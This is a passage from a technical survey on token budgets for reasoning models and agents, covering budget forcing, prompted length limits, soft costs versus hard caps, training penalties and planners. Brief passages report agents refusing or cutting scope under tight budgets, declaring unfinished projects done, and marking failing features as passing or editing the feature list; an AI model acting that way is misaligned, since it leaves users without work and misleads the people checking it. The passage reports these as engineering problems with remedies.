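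The researchers used the same three small models as Ghosal and colleagues, and highlighted a GSM8K result in which "Wait" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and the learned token raised it by 4.2. Where "Wait" did not help, as on some competition problems, the learned token gave no statistically significant gain either.

The scoring method made a large difference. The usual scoring program accepts only boxed answers, and the learned token made models more likely to box their answers. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K with up to three extensions. For the second row, another model also read the responses in which the program found no answer.

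| Scoring | No extension | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 66.0% | 62.9% | 80.9% |
| Other formats also accepted | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |

Under strict scoring, "Wait" appears to hurt performance, and the learned token's gain is nearly three times as large as under the fairer scoring. If very long reasoning makes models abandon the expected format, strict scoring could also exaggerate a decline like the one Ghosal and colleagues measured.

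### Stating a length in the prompt

A developer who uses a model through a company's service often can't control its individual tokens, but can ask it to reason for less time. Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with three such requests: a token limit, a limit on the number of steps (about 100 tokens each), and a general instruction to think for a short or long time. They tested each method at several settings on AIME24.

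| Method | Settings that stayed within the limit | Accuracy as reasoning grew | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | Rose | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | Fell | 40.0% |
| Token limit and budget forcing | 100% | Rose | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | Rose slightly | 36.7% |
| Short or long thinking | 50% | Rose | 36.7% |

There were five settings for each method except the last, which had two. The model could not reliably count tokens, even after training. Given a step limit, it wrote a few long steps or many short ones, so the total length hardly changed. Adding budget forcing to the token limit brought the length under control but left the best score at 40%, so better length control can't fully explain budget forcing's lead.

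Asking a model to stay under a token limit can still save many tokens if the limit is realistic. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) first prompt the model to estimate the minimum number of tokens that a complete and accurate response needs. They then give it the question and tell it to think step by step using fewer tokens than it estimated.

Across six sets of mathematics questions, this cut GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 tokens to 149 and its cost by 59%. Average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell more on college-level questions, from 78% to 70%, but rose by three points on GSM8K.

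A very low token budget can produce longer reasoning than a higher one. In one example, the model used 258 tokens without a budget, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity" and suggest that a model ignores a limit it can't meet and returns to longer reasoning.

They also searched for the best token budget for each question. The search starts at half the model's normal length and keeps halving the stated budget as long as the answer stays correct and actual use falls. Because the search requires knowing the correct answer, it can't set the budget for a new question, but it can produce training examples. After training on these, Llama-3.1-8B used 140 tokens per GSM8K problem, down from 242, and its accuracy did not fall.

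Recent tests show that small open models still follow requested lengths poorly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on GSM8K problems when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was about the same at every requested length. The model seems to have reasoned for about as long as the problem needed, adjusting slightly toward the requested length.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, asked seven open models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens on programming tasks. The request substantially reduced overruns in only one model, OLMo3-7B, whose share of runs over that limit fell from 36% to 22%. It made overruns worse in OpenReason-7B. A vaguer instruction to keep the reasoning brief lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by at least 17 percentage points, although that model rarely ran out of tokens anyway.

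Even an official limit on thinking tokens may not control how long a model reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) set ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens through a service that connects to several companies' models. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens at all three, because the service converts the number into a general effort level. DeepSeek R1 exceeded the lowest ceiling in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Developers who rely on such a setting should therefore measure the tokens actually used.

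Training can improve obedience. For example, *BudgetThinker* (2025) combines special control tokens with two stages of training, and other methods penalize excess length.

### How good are answers forced early?

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested GSM8K with a plain cap of 512 tokens. Responses that ended naturally were correct 99.0% of the time, while truncated ones were correct 31.8% of the time. This gap overstates the damage from the cap, because responses to easier problems are more likely to finish within it.

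A model forced to stop reasoning still needs enough tokens to write its answer. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared a plain cap of 512 tokens with a version that ended the reasoning after 512 tokens and allowed 1,500 more for the answer. The second version produced clearly fewer truncated responses and more readable answers in nine of 12 combinations of model and task. Because it both forced the reasoning to end and added tokens for the answer, the extra tokens may account for much of the improvement.

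Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such answers in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*. They recorded the reasoning of seven current reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut this reasoning at various lengths and asked each model to answer from its own shortened reasoning. If a run had finished before the cut, they kept its original answer.

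| Reasoning tokens allowed | 0 | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 16,000 | No cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 53.4% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| Cost compared with no cut | 5% | 22% | 38% | 58% | 88% | 100% |

Accuracy declines gradually as the limit tightens. With a 4,000-token limit, the models lost about two points of accuracy and saved 42% of the cost. But these averages understate the effect on interrupted runs, because they include many runs that the limit did not affect. A 1,500-token limit interrupted about 42% of runs and lowered overall accuracy by about five points. The models answered 56.4% of the interrupted questions correctly, and the limit must have lowered accuracy on those questions by roughly 12 points.

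The loss in accuracy also depended on the subject. At 1,500 tokens, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only from 95.1% to 94.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

A different model can answer from the unfinished reasoning. Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing any text, averaged 75.8% when given 1,500 tokens of another model's reasoning, four percentage points more than the models that wrote the reasoning. Part of this lead came from Jev's own knowledge, since it scored 68.0% without any reasoning. Unfinished reasoning could also mislead Jev. When it was given the first tenth of the reasoning, 6.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 3.7% changed from right to wrong.

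A model that reasons less from the start may be a better choice than one that is interrupted. GPT-6 Luna, set to low effort, cost less than every combination of Jev and a model cut off at 1,500 tokens, and it was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons.

Multiple-choice questions inflate the accuracy of forced answers because even a guess may be right. On MATH-500, where the model has to produce the answer itself, *ThinkBit* (2026) forced Qwen3-1.7B to answer after 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy again fell gradually as the limit tightened, from 90.0% at 16,000 tokens to 74.2% at 1,000. Without forcing, it was 90.2%.

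Forcing a model to answer can raise its score when it would otherwise never answer. In the same study, a heavily compressed version of the model scored 41.4% when forced to answer after 1,000 tokens and 27.8% when allowed to run to 32,000. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports forcing small Qwen models to stop reasoning at 32,000 tokens because they sometimes reasoned indefinitely.

Twist and colleagues found the same problem in programming. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the runs spent all 32,000 tokens on reasoning and produced no code. Across the study, 94% of such runs contained a repetitive loop. Ending the reasoning at a moderate length raised CodeReason-7B's average accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, although they chose the best length after seeing the results. On harder programming tasks, the larger Qwen models often kept improving with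 more reasoning, so one limit would not suit every model.

Software can force a model to stop reasoning gradually. In translation tests, Li and colleagues began to nudge the model at about 95% of the budget by making a line break and the end-of-thinking token more likely, which gave it a chance to finish its thought. If the model still hadn't stopped at the limit, the software inserted both. Their main experiments varied the size of the budget but not how the reasoning ended, so they don't show how much the nudge improves the answer.

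### Forcing an agent to stop

Cutting a model's reasoning short has no effect outside the text. The model can still answer from an unfinished calculation, and the missing part does no harm. But an agent has usually changed something by the time its budget runs low, and those changes remain whatever its last message says.

Suppose a coding agent is renaming a function that eight files use, and the harness forces a final answer after the agent has changed five of them. The agent can describe its progress accurately, but the program no longer runs. If an agent is instead stopped after filling a shopping basket but before sending the order, it hasn't broken anything, but the user won't receive the items.

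Inserting the end-of-thinking token ends an agent's reasoning but may not stop the agent, because its next step may be another tool call. Forcing a model to answer a question early may produce a wrong answer, but forcing an agent to act early may cause damage such as deleting the wrong file. Forcing an agent to reflect by inserting "Wait" is also most useful before it acts, because reflection can correct a miscount in its reasoning but can't undo an action such as sending an email.

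The accuracy curves for forced answers therefore apply best to agents that only have to produce an answer, such as a research agent that has already collected its sources. When an agent that makes changes is cut short, the harness also has to deal with the partly finished work. In the renaming example, someone still has to change the other three files or restore the first five.

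## Do soft costs degrade more gracefully than a hard cut-off?

A hard cap ends a run at a fixed point, whatever state the work is in. A soft cost charges for every token and lets the agent decide when more work is no longer worth the price, so the agent can stop at a convenient point. But an agent that knows about a hard cap can also plan to reach a convenient stopping point before the cap. In theory, the main difference is that when the work costs more than expected, a soft cost lets spending rise past the level where a hard cap would stop it.

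### Two ways to state the problem

Let q(b) be the expected score of the result when the agent spends b tokens. Under a cap of B tokens, the agent should

maximize q(b) subject to b ≤ B.

Under a price of λ per token, it should

maximize q(b) − λb.

If each extra token adds less to the score than the one before, any cap of B tokens that limits the agent has a matching price per token, equal to what the last token under the cap adds to the score. At that price, the agent would choose to spend exactly B tokens. CLEAR, the program that chose which mathematics questions to attempt, relied on such a price.

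The match no longer holds when work is all or nothing. Suppose a repair takes 50,000 tokens and is worth 20 points if finished and nothing otherwise. If the penalty is 0.3 points per 1,000 tokens, the agent loses 15 points and does the repair. If the penalty is 0.5 points, it would lose 25, so it never starts. No penalty makes the agent deliver half a repair for 10 points, because an unfinished repair is worth nothing.

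### Ten subtasks and a report

Suppose a job has ten independent subtasks worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 point. Each takes 8,000 tokens, and the agent does the most valuable ones first. It then writes a 5,000-token report, which the user needs in order to use the work. The whole job would take 85,000 tokens, but the cap is 60,000.

An agent that has no information about the cap finishes seven subtasks and is halfway through the eighth when the harness stops it, so it produces no report. An agent that reserves tokens for the report stops after six subtasks. A third agent has no cap but loses 0.45 points per 1,000 tokens, or 3.6 points per subtask, so it does the seven subtasks worth 4 points or more. The table also shows the results if each subtask takes 12,000 tokens.

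| Agent | 8,000 tokens per subtask | 12,000 tokens per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the cap | 7 done, no report, 60,000 tokens | 5 done, no report, 60,000 tokens |
| Reserves the report | 6 done, value 45, 53,000 tokens | 4 done, value 34, 53,000 tokens |
| Pays 0.45 per 1,000 tokens | 7 done, value 49, 61,000 tokens | 5 done, value 40, 65,000 tokens |
| Pays 0.55 per 1,000 tokens | 6 done, value 45, 53,000 tokens | 4 done, value 34, 53,000 tokens |

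When subtasks take more tokens, the capped agent, which reserves tokens for its report, loses 11 points and uses the same number of tokens as before. The agent with a soft cost of 0.45 loses only 9 points but uses 4,000 more tokens. It appears to degrade more gracefully only because its soft cost is low enough for it to use the extra tokens. At 0.55, it makes exactly the same choices as the capped agent.

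The cap alone doesn't cause a sudden drop either. For the agent that reserves tokens for its report, the value increases in steps with the cap, from 10 points at 13,000 tokens to 19 at 21,000 and finally 55 at 85,000. The unaware agent delivers nothing under any cap below 85,000. A soft cost can also fail abruptly if the harness enforces a cap that the price doesn't reflect. Under a 60,000-token cap, the agent with a price of 0.45 would lose the last fifth of its report in the first case and the whole report in the second.

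### Scoring partial work

Comparing caps and costs requires a score for unfinished work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose the Graceful Degradation Score (GDS), which is the weighted share of subtasks that the agent completed correctly:

GDS = Σ wᵢ · dᵢ,

where dᵢ is 1 if subtask i is done correctly and 0 if not, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. An agent that completes eight of ten equally weighted subtasks scores 0.8, while a pass-or-fail grader gives it zero. For one database bug, the weights are 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.

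Whether an agent's performance appears to degrade gracefully depends on how the subtasks are weighted. In the ten-subtask job, if the weights were proportional to the points, the unaware agent would score 49/55, or 0.89, although it never wrote the report that the user needs. The agent that did write a report would score only 0.82. Making the report a subtask would narrow the gap, but a weighted sum would still give credit for the other subtasks when the report is missing, even though they are useless without it.

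Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. In a plain agent loop, the average GDS fell from 0.81 on the shortest tasks to 0.59 on the longest, and the share of runs that fully succeeded fell from 76% to 53%. If successful runs score 1, failed runs averaged about 0.21 on the shortest tasks and 0.13 on the longest. So most of the gradual decline in GDS came from more runs failing, and failed runs earned little partial credit.

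The researchers varied the length of the task but gave every run the same limits, including 120,000 input tokens, so longer tasks may have been more tightly constrained. To show how an agent degrades as its budget shrinks, someone would have to calculate the GDS for the same tasks at several caps or prices.

### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic offers an advisory token limit, called a task budget, in beta for some Claude models. The developer sets the limit for the whole run, and Anthropic's server adds a countdown that only the model can see to the conversation. The model is supposed to pace itself as the count runs down and finish with a summary or progress report.

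The countdown covers reasoning, tool calls, tool results and visible text, and it counts each of them once. In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check a codebase for security problems:

1. It writes 5,000 tokens, including its first tool call, which leaves about 95,000.
2. It reads a 2,800-token result and writes another 4,000 tokens, which leaves 88,200.
3. It reads a 1,200-token result and writes a 6,000-token report, which leaves 81,000.

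The harness resends the earlier conversation at every step, but a task budget's countdown leaves out the resent text. A file resent 40 times is deducted only once, so the budget is a poor guide to the bill on long runs. If a developer tries to correct for this by subtracting the resent text too, the countdown falls too quickly and Claude wraps up early.

Nothing forces the run to stop when the countdown reaches zero. Claude may go past zero to finish a step if stopping partway would do more harm. Anthropic's server does enforce the "max_tokens" ceiling on each reply, and Anthropic recommends using it with the countdown to get a hard cap on cost. But an agent that keeps making requests can exceed any total, so a firm limit on the whole run needs another mechanism, such as a running count kept by the harness.

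Anthropic warns that a clearly insufficient budget can lead Claude to refuse the task, cut its scope aggressively or stop early with a partial result. Its example is 20,000 tokens, the smallest budget the system accepts, for several hours of coding. An advisory limit can therefore end work as abruptly as a hard cut-off, since a refusal leaves the user with nothing even though no rule forced the agent to stop. If the budget is fixed, though, an immediate refusal wastes fewer tokens than an attempt that uses all 20,000 and produces nothing usable.

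To avoid this, Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then set the initial budget near the 99th percentile. Only about one task in a hundred would have exceeded that budget, so it would mainly restrain extreme runs.

All of this comes from documentation, and Anthropic has published no measurements of how often Claude overshoots or refuses, or whether its partial results are better than those from a hard cap. The countdown might also cause context anxiety in models such as Claude Fable 5. That model supports task budgets, but Anthropic advises developers to hide countdowns from it where they can.

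### When the agent is told the price

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) told Qwen3-8B the penalty for exploring, whereas a task budget doesn't specify what a saved token is worth. Each exploratory step multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.8, for example, a correct answer after two steps earned 0.64 of the full reward.

In the simplest task, one of three boxes held a prize, and the agent could check a box for a penalty or commit to one. The best policy is to commit once the most likely box's probability of holding the prize is higher than the factor. If that probability is 60%, the agent should commit when the factor is 0.5 and check first when it is 0.8. When the prompt gave the probabilities, the model followed the best policy in 94% of 100 puzzles. Without them, it lacked the information to work out the policy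 and followed it in 23%. With reasoning turned off, it followed the policy in only 20% of puzzles, even when it had the probabilities.

In realistic tasks, the agent has to estimate the probabilities itself. Ding and colleagues gave the model 1,000 factual questions and let it look up information before answering, at a different price for each question. The lookup is worthwhile if

γ · p_lookup ≥ p_direct,

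where γ is the factor and the two probabilities are the chances of answering correctly with and without a lookup. The model responded only weakly to the price. Its average reward was 0.283, compared with 0.213 for always looking up and 0.226 for never doing so. Adding a corrected estimate of the model's own confidence to the prompt raised the reward to 0.293.

A coding task showed more clearly that the agent wasn't weighing penalties. It had to read a data file in an unknown format, and could either test its guesses about the format or just run its code. It always tested first, even when testing carried the larger penalty. Training it with the discounted reward didn't change this. When the researchers gave it a small model's predictions of the format, the agent varied its approach with the size of the penalties, and the trained agent's reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

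The gains are small, but they show that under a soft cost, an agent has to know roughly how much the next step will add to q in order to maximize q(b) − λb. An agent that follows the same routine at every price won't cut back when tokens become expensive, so it will still need a cap.

### Results that arrive late

A deadline can also be hard or soft. A market report that arrives an hour late usually keeps some of its value, but the simulated laboratory of Barazandeh and colleagues discarded late answers and rejected the sample instead. Their study therefore shows what is lost under a hard deadline, but not how an answer's value declines the later it arrives.

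Their published averages do allow a rough calculation for a softer deadline. With 2.1 seconds allowed, 45% of Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning answers arrived on time, with an average gain over rejection of 0.051, against 0.251 for the late ones. If late answers kept a share ρ of their gain, reasoning would deliver

0.4525 × 0.0509 + 0.5475 × 0.2511 × ρ ≈ 0.023 + 0.137ρ

per decision. Answering directly delivered about 0.049, almost all of it on time. Reasoning would therefore be the better choice if late answers kept more than about a fifth of their value, while under the hard deadline it delivers less than half as much. The calculation assumes that the model would give the same answers under either rule.

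The size of the drop at a hard deadline also depends on what replaces a late answer. Barazandeh and colleagues simulated requesting a direct answer and a reasoning answer at the same time, and using the direct one if the other was late. Averaged over five deadlines from 2.1 to 60 seconds, this scored 0.0077 higher per decision than the better of the two modes alone, but it cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A test on new decisions at the two shortest deadlines was inconclusive. When the researchers instead scored each late answer as if the laboratory had accepted the sample, lateness lowered the score far more.

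### Training models to use less

Developers can also apply a soft cost during training, so that the model learns to finish before the cap. Quantities defined in *The Coupling Tax* show how this helps. Accuracy under a cap of b tokens is

q(b) = F(b) · a_done + (1 − F(b)) · a_cut,

where F(b) is the share of replies that end by themselves within the cap, a_done is their accuracy, and a_cut is the accuracy of truncated replies. On grade-school mathematics problems, a_cut was 31.8% at 512 tokens but close to zero at 128, where almost no truncated reply contained an answer. Budget forcing raises a_cut by getting an answer out of unfinished reasoning. A length penalty raises F(b).

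In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used penalty of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A truncated reply normally earned −1 even if its reasoning was sound, which could make the reward a misleading signal of reasoning quality. They tried two remedies. The first, masking, leaves truncated replies out of the training update. The second is a penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at the maximum of 20,480. A correct reply of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, earns 0.5 instead of 1.

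Masking raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 30% to 36%. An unrelated change raised it to 38%, and the gradual penalty then raised it to 41%. Because the researchers added these changes one after another, the results don't show how the penalty alone would compare with plain truncation. *VL Norm* (2025) found that neither masking nor the penalty helped a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. Masking led to the longest replies, while the penalty shortened replies so much that it limited the model's exploration and performance.

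Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length stated in the prompt. For a target of n tokens and a reply of y tokens, the first version of the reward is

r = c − 0.0003 · |n − y|,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct reply that misses the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction earns 0.7. The second version treats the target as a maximum:

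r = c · clip(α(n − y) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.8 when it is 1,000 tokens under the maximum, 0.5 at the maximum and 0.2 when it is 1,000 over. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual penalty because the training method learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. If every attempt overran a hard limit and earned zero, the model would have nothing to learn from. The developers of a larger model later used both rewards, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

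At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher on mathematics than a closely related model under budget forcing. It also lost less accuracy each time the length was halved. However, L1 had been trained to reason at short lengths and the other model had not, so that training alone, rather than the soft penalty, could explain the difference. *Budget Internalization* found a similarly gentle decline in a model trained under a fixed cap of 4,000 tokens.

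L1 doesn't remove the need for a cap either. Its average length on mathematics was within about 3% of the target, but replies that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. The typical error of a single reply (root mean square) was 18%. On tasks unlike its training data, even the average was off by 20% to 40%.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares training for brevity with truncation at about the same length. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4% on mathematics with a cap of 8,000 tokens and 31.9% with a cap of 2,048, which 93% of replies hit. Two versions trained to be brief scored 61.0% and 62.3% at around 2,000 tokens. But the 2,000 appears to be an average, which would let them write more on hard problems and less on easy ones, while the cap applied to every reply. The truncated model also wasn't trained to work within the cap.

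### Caps and costs compared on agents

Lamb and colleagues made the most direct comparison for agents. They trained the same small Qwen3.5 models with ten rules for handling overspending. The budgets limited steps, tokens or tool calls in everyday digital tasks, and turns in a simple grid world. At each budget, they measured how often each agent finished within the limit and how far it fell short of the best method at that budget. The table shows seven of the rules. Its middle column gives the reward for a run that succeeds after using 150% of its budget.

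| Rule in training | Reward at 150% | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run at the budget | Not reached | 7.56 points |
| Zero for any overspending | 0 | 3.33 points |
| −1 for any overspending | −1 | 6.00 points |
| Penalty that grows from the budget to twice the budget | 0.75 | 14.01 points |
| Cost from the first action | 0.25 | 3.75 points |
| Curved penalty beyond the budget | 0.54 | 3.82 points |
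| Growing penalty plus a learned charge | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 points |

The first two rules give the clearest comparison. Both give no reward to a run that needs more than its budget, but the second lets the run continue. The model can then learn from what it did after the limit, as long as another attempt at the same task earned a reward. Letting runs continue halved the average gap, although stopping them at the budget uses less compute in training.

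Gradual penalties were not consistently better than a sharp one. Giving zero for any overspending did better than most of them, and the penalty modeled on *DAPO* did worst. One likely reason is that a success at 150% of the budget still earned 0.75, while a failure within budget earned nothing, which rewarded overspending. *DAPO*'s original penalty reached its maximum at an enforced cap, whereas this version began only at the budget, so its poor result isn't evidence against the original.

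The best rule on average combined a price with a limit. It aims to keep the share of runs that overspend at each budget b below a tolerated level δ, and adjusts a charge λ_b to achieve this:

new λ_b = max(0, λ_b + β(p_b − δ)),

where p_b is the share of runs that overspent and β sets how fast the charge changes. (The rule also puts a ceiling on the charge.) Each budget has its own charge so that an agent can't overspend on tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. Most of the rules had only one training run per setting, so the small differences between the best ones may be due to chance.

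These results show how to train an agent for a hard limit. They provide little evidence about graceful degradation, because an agent got no credit for partial work or for finishing late. Lamb and colleagues also conclude that a strict budget still needs a cut-off, since no rule made the agents comply every time.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares soft and hard limits while an agent is working. Some agents were only told what their tool calls cost, while for others the harness blocked any call that would exceed the budget. With cost information in its prompt, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded more often than without it but still went over budget in 32.8% of tasks. This study also measured only whether agents passed each task, not how much of it they completed.

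Removing a cap gives a rough idea of how much softening it could help. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, and the harness stopped 21 runs at that limit. When the paper repeated those runs without the cut-off, some agents did substantially better, but most still fell short of the underlying model's own performance for reasons other than the budget. One agent had submitted an incomplete file with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

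No published experiment appears to compare the same agent's partial results under a known hard cap and under a soft cost. Average spending would need to be the same in both conditions. Otherwise, a low price would seem to make the agent degrade more gracefully simply because it let the agent use more tokens, as in the ten-subtask example. The agent would also need equally clear information about its cap and its price. If it knew the price but not the cap, the comparison would mostly measure the value of that information.

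## How can a run be set up to end with a usable partial result?

Some runs will stop before the agent finishes the task, whether the limit is a hard cap or a price. A developer can prepare by planning how the agent uses its budget, saving working versions along the way, and making sure the user gets a report.

### Checking whether the agent can afford its plan

To stop agents from overspending on tools, *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* proposes a planner called INTENT, which checks every tool call before the harness makes it:

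1. The agent proposes a call and explains what it wants to learn.
2. A second model, trained on records of earlier tool calls, imitates the tools. The agent continues with these simulated results, all of them successful, until it reaches an answer. This shows which tools it plans to pay for.
3. For each planned call, INTENT estimates the probability ρ that the real tool would give the agent what it wants. It divides the price by ρ, because an agent that retries until it succeeds makes 1/ρ attempts on average.
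4. INTENT adds up these costs and multiplies the total by a caution factor γ. It allows the call if the agent can afford it and the total fits the remaining budget. Otherwise it sends back the plan with the estimated probabilities, and the agent tries another approach.

Suppose an agent has 50 units left and plans to use a 15-unit tool with a 75% chance of success and a 20-unit tool with a 50% chance. The prices add up to 35, but the expected cost is 15/0.75 + 20/0.5 = 60. INTENT rejects the plan if γ is 1 but accepts it if γ is 0.8, which lowers the total to 48. Because the forecast can be wrong, the check on each call enforces the cap.

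The test used 765 tool-use tasks, each with a budget of 50 units. Every task offered 20 tools, with random prices between 5 and 50. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in the prompt, cap not enforced | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| A quota for each tool, cap enforced | 46.4% | 57.7% |
| BATS, cap enforced | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| One ordinary simulation per call, cap enforced | 58.9% | 71.4% |
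| INTENT, cap enforced | 63.8% | 76.0% |

INTENT outperformed the prompt partly because of enforcement. It solved 11 percentage points more tasks than the better of BATS and the quotas with GPT-4.1 mini, and 18 more with GPT-5 nano. About five points came from estimating the cost of retries, since the version with one ordinary simulation relied on whatever that simulation produced.

INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agent with prices in its prompt, but with GPT-4.1 mini it cut average tool spending from 43.4 units to 24.9. It therefore makes most sense when tools cost much more than tokens. The developer also has to train the second model, although a few thousand records were enough for strong results. The test counted only solved tasks, so it doesn't show whether the failed runs left anything useful.

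### Narrowing the search as the budget runs down

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng et al., 2026) describes the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), a search method for question answering that needs no extra training and keeps several lines of investigation open at once. The model first writes a short outline and estimates how many tool calls it will need. After each step, the same model scores how much the step added. Li and colleagues score individual steps because models tend to be overconfident when they judge their work as a whole. If a step added nothing, the model tries a different direction. Once a line's total score passes a threshold, the model writes an answer.

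To choose which line to continue, BAVT gives each one the weight

w = V^(1/r),

where V is the line's score and r is the share of the budget left, counted in tool calls or tokens, whichever is scarcer. Suppose there are two lines and one scores twice as high as the other. With the full budget, BAVT picks the better line two times out of three. With a quarter left, the weights are 16 to 1 and it picks the better line 94% of the time. With a tenth left, it almost always does.

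BAVT also forces an answer if the model hasn't given one by the time the tool calls run out or the remaining tokens fall below a set share of the budget. The harness stops the search and makes the model answer from the search path with the highest score.

Li and colleagues tested BAVT on four sets of questions that take several lookups in Wikipedia. With five tool calls and 2,000 output tokens, GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% of the questions exactly right on average. A majority vote over independent attempts scored 19.4% with the same budget, and needed 20 calls and 8,000 tokens to reach 33.4%. At ten calls and 4,000 tokens, the researchers added the parts of BAVT one at a time:

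| Version | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 26.8% |
| Several lines, chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Lines chosen by score | 30.9% |
| Lines chosen by score and remaining budget | 38.8% |

Keeping several lines of investigation open therefore hurt results until the method had a way to choose between them. Some of BAVT's advantage at the tightest budget may come from forcing an answer when it has none, whereas the majority vote counted only finished attempts. The researchers did not test the effect of this rule separately. The budget also left out input tokens, although the critic has to read the investigation so far after every step.

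The paper proves that BAVT will almost certainly reach an answer, though not necessarily a correct one, if its budget is large enough. The budget required depends on the lowest probability that BAVT picks a useful line. With ten lines, scores between 0.1 and 1 and an exponent of at most 5, that probability could be 0.1⁵/10, or one in a million. The budget would then have to exceed a million steps, so the proof doesn't cover a budget of five calls.

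### Saving work during the run

Both planners were built for tasks that end in an answer. An agent that builds software also has to leave its files in a state that someone else can use. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed to do this when asked to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions.

The agent often tried to build everything at once and filled its context window partway through a feature. In the next session, it started with half-written, undocumented code and had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the basic program to work again. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see that a lot was already there, and declare the job done.

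Anthropic's remedy begins with a separate first session that writes no features. It creates four things:

- a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, all marked as failing;
- a progress file, in which each session records what it did;
- a script that starts the program;
- a first commit, which is a saved version of the files that anyone can restore later.

In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and commit history, works on one feature, and leaves the code in a "clean state", with no major bugs and documentation good enough for another developer to start on something new. It then commits its changes and updates the progress file.

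These steps address both failures. If a cap interrupts a session, the next one can return to the last commit and lose only the work since then. An agent inclined to declare the project done can see how many features are still marked as failing, but this check works only if the agent doesn't alter the feature list itself. According to notes on the method from the AI Engineer conference (2026), Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown text file. The format doesn't prevent such edits, but a harness could by rejecting any change except to the pass marks.

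An agent can also mark a feature as passing when it isn't. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, offers a loop in which a separate judge must see evidence, such as a successful test run, before the agent may finish. If the evidence is missing, the judge sends feedback to the agent, and the loop repeats until the goal is met or it reaches a hard cap. Extra agents can be expensive. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a later Anthropic harness with a planner and an evaluator took six hours and cost $200, compared with 20 minutes and $9 for a single prompt, but only the harness produced a working program.

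Saving has a cost too, so an agent shouldn't do it after every small change. Suppose each save costs s tokens, the agent saves after every k tokens of work, and a cap the agent can't see ends the run at about B tokens. Saving costs about sB/k tokens, and the cut-off destroys k/2 tokens of work on average. The total is lowest when

k = √(2sB).

If a save uses 1,000 tokens and the budget is 200,000, the agent should save about every 20,000 tokens. It would use 10,000 tokens on saves and lose an average of another 10,000 tokens of unsaved work at the cut-off. An agent that can see the cap can lose less work by making its last save just before the cut-off.

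A long feature list also takes time to write and build. According to the instructions for *autonomous coding*, a demonstration of the method, the first session takes several minutes to write 200 test cases, each later session can take 5 to 15 minutes, and building all 200 features typically takes many hours. The instructions suggest 20 to 50 features for a quicker result.

Anthropic recommends the method, which it developed through its own experiments, but gives no success rates with and without the files. Newer models may also need less instruction. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. As with context resets, a developer should check whether each instruction still helps. Commits are still worth keeping,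 because even a very capable agent can lose unsaved work when it reaches a cap.

### Submitting the current state automatically

When a run reaches its cap, the harness can submit whatever the agent has produced. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to an early coding agent. If a software repair cost more than $4, the harness submitted the existing edits. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 286 of 2,294 tasks, at an average cost of $1.59 per solved task.

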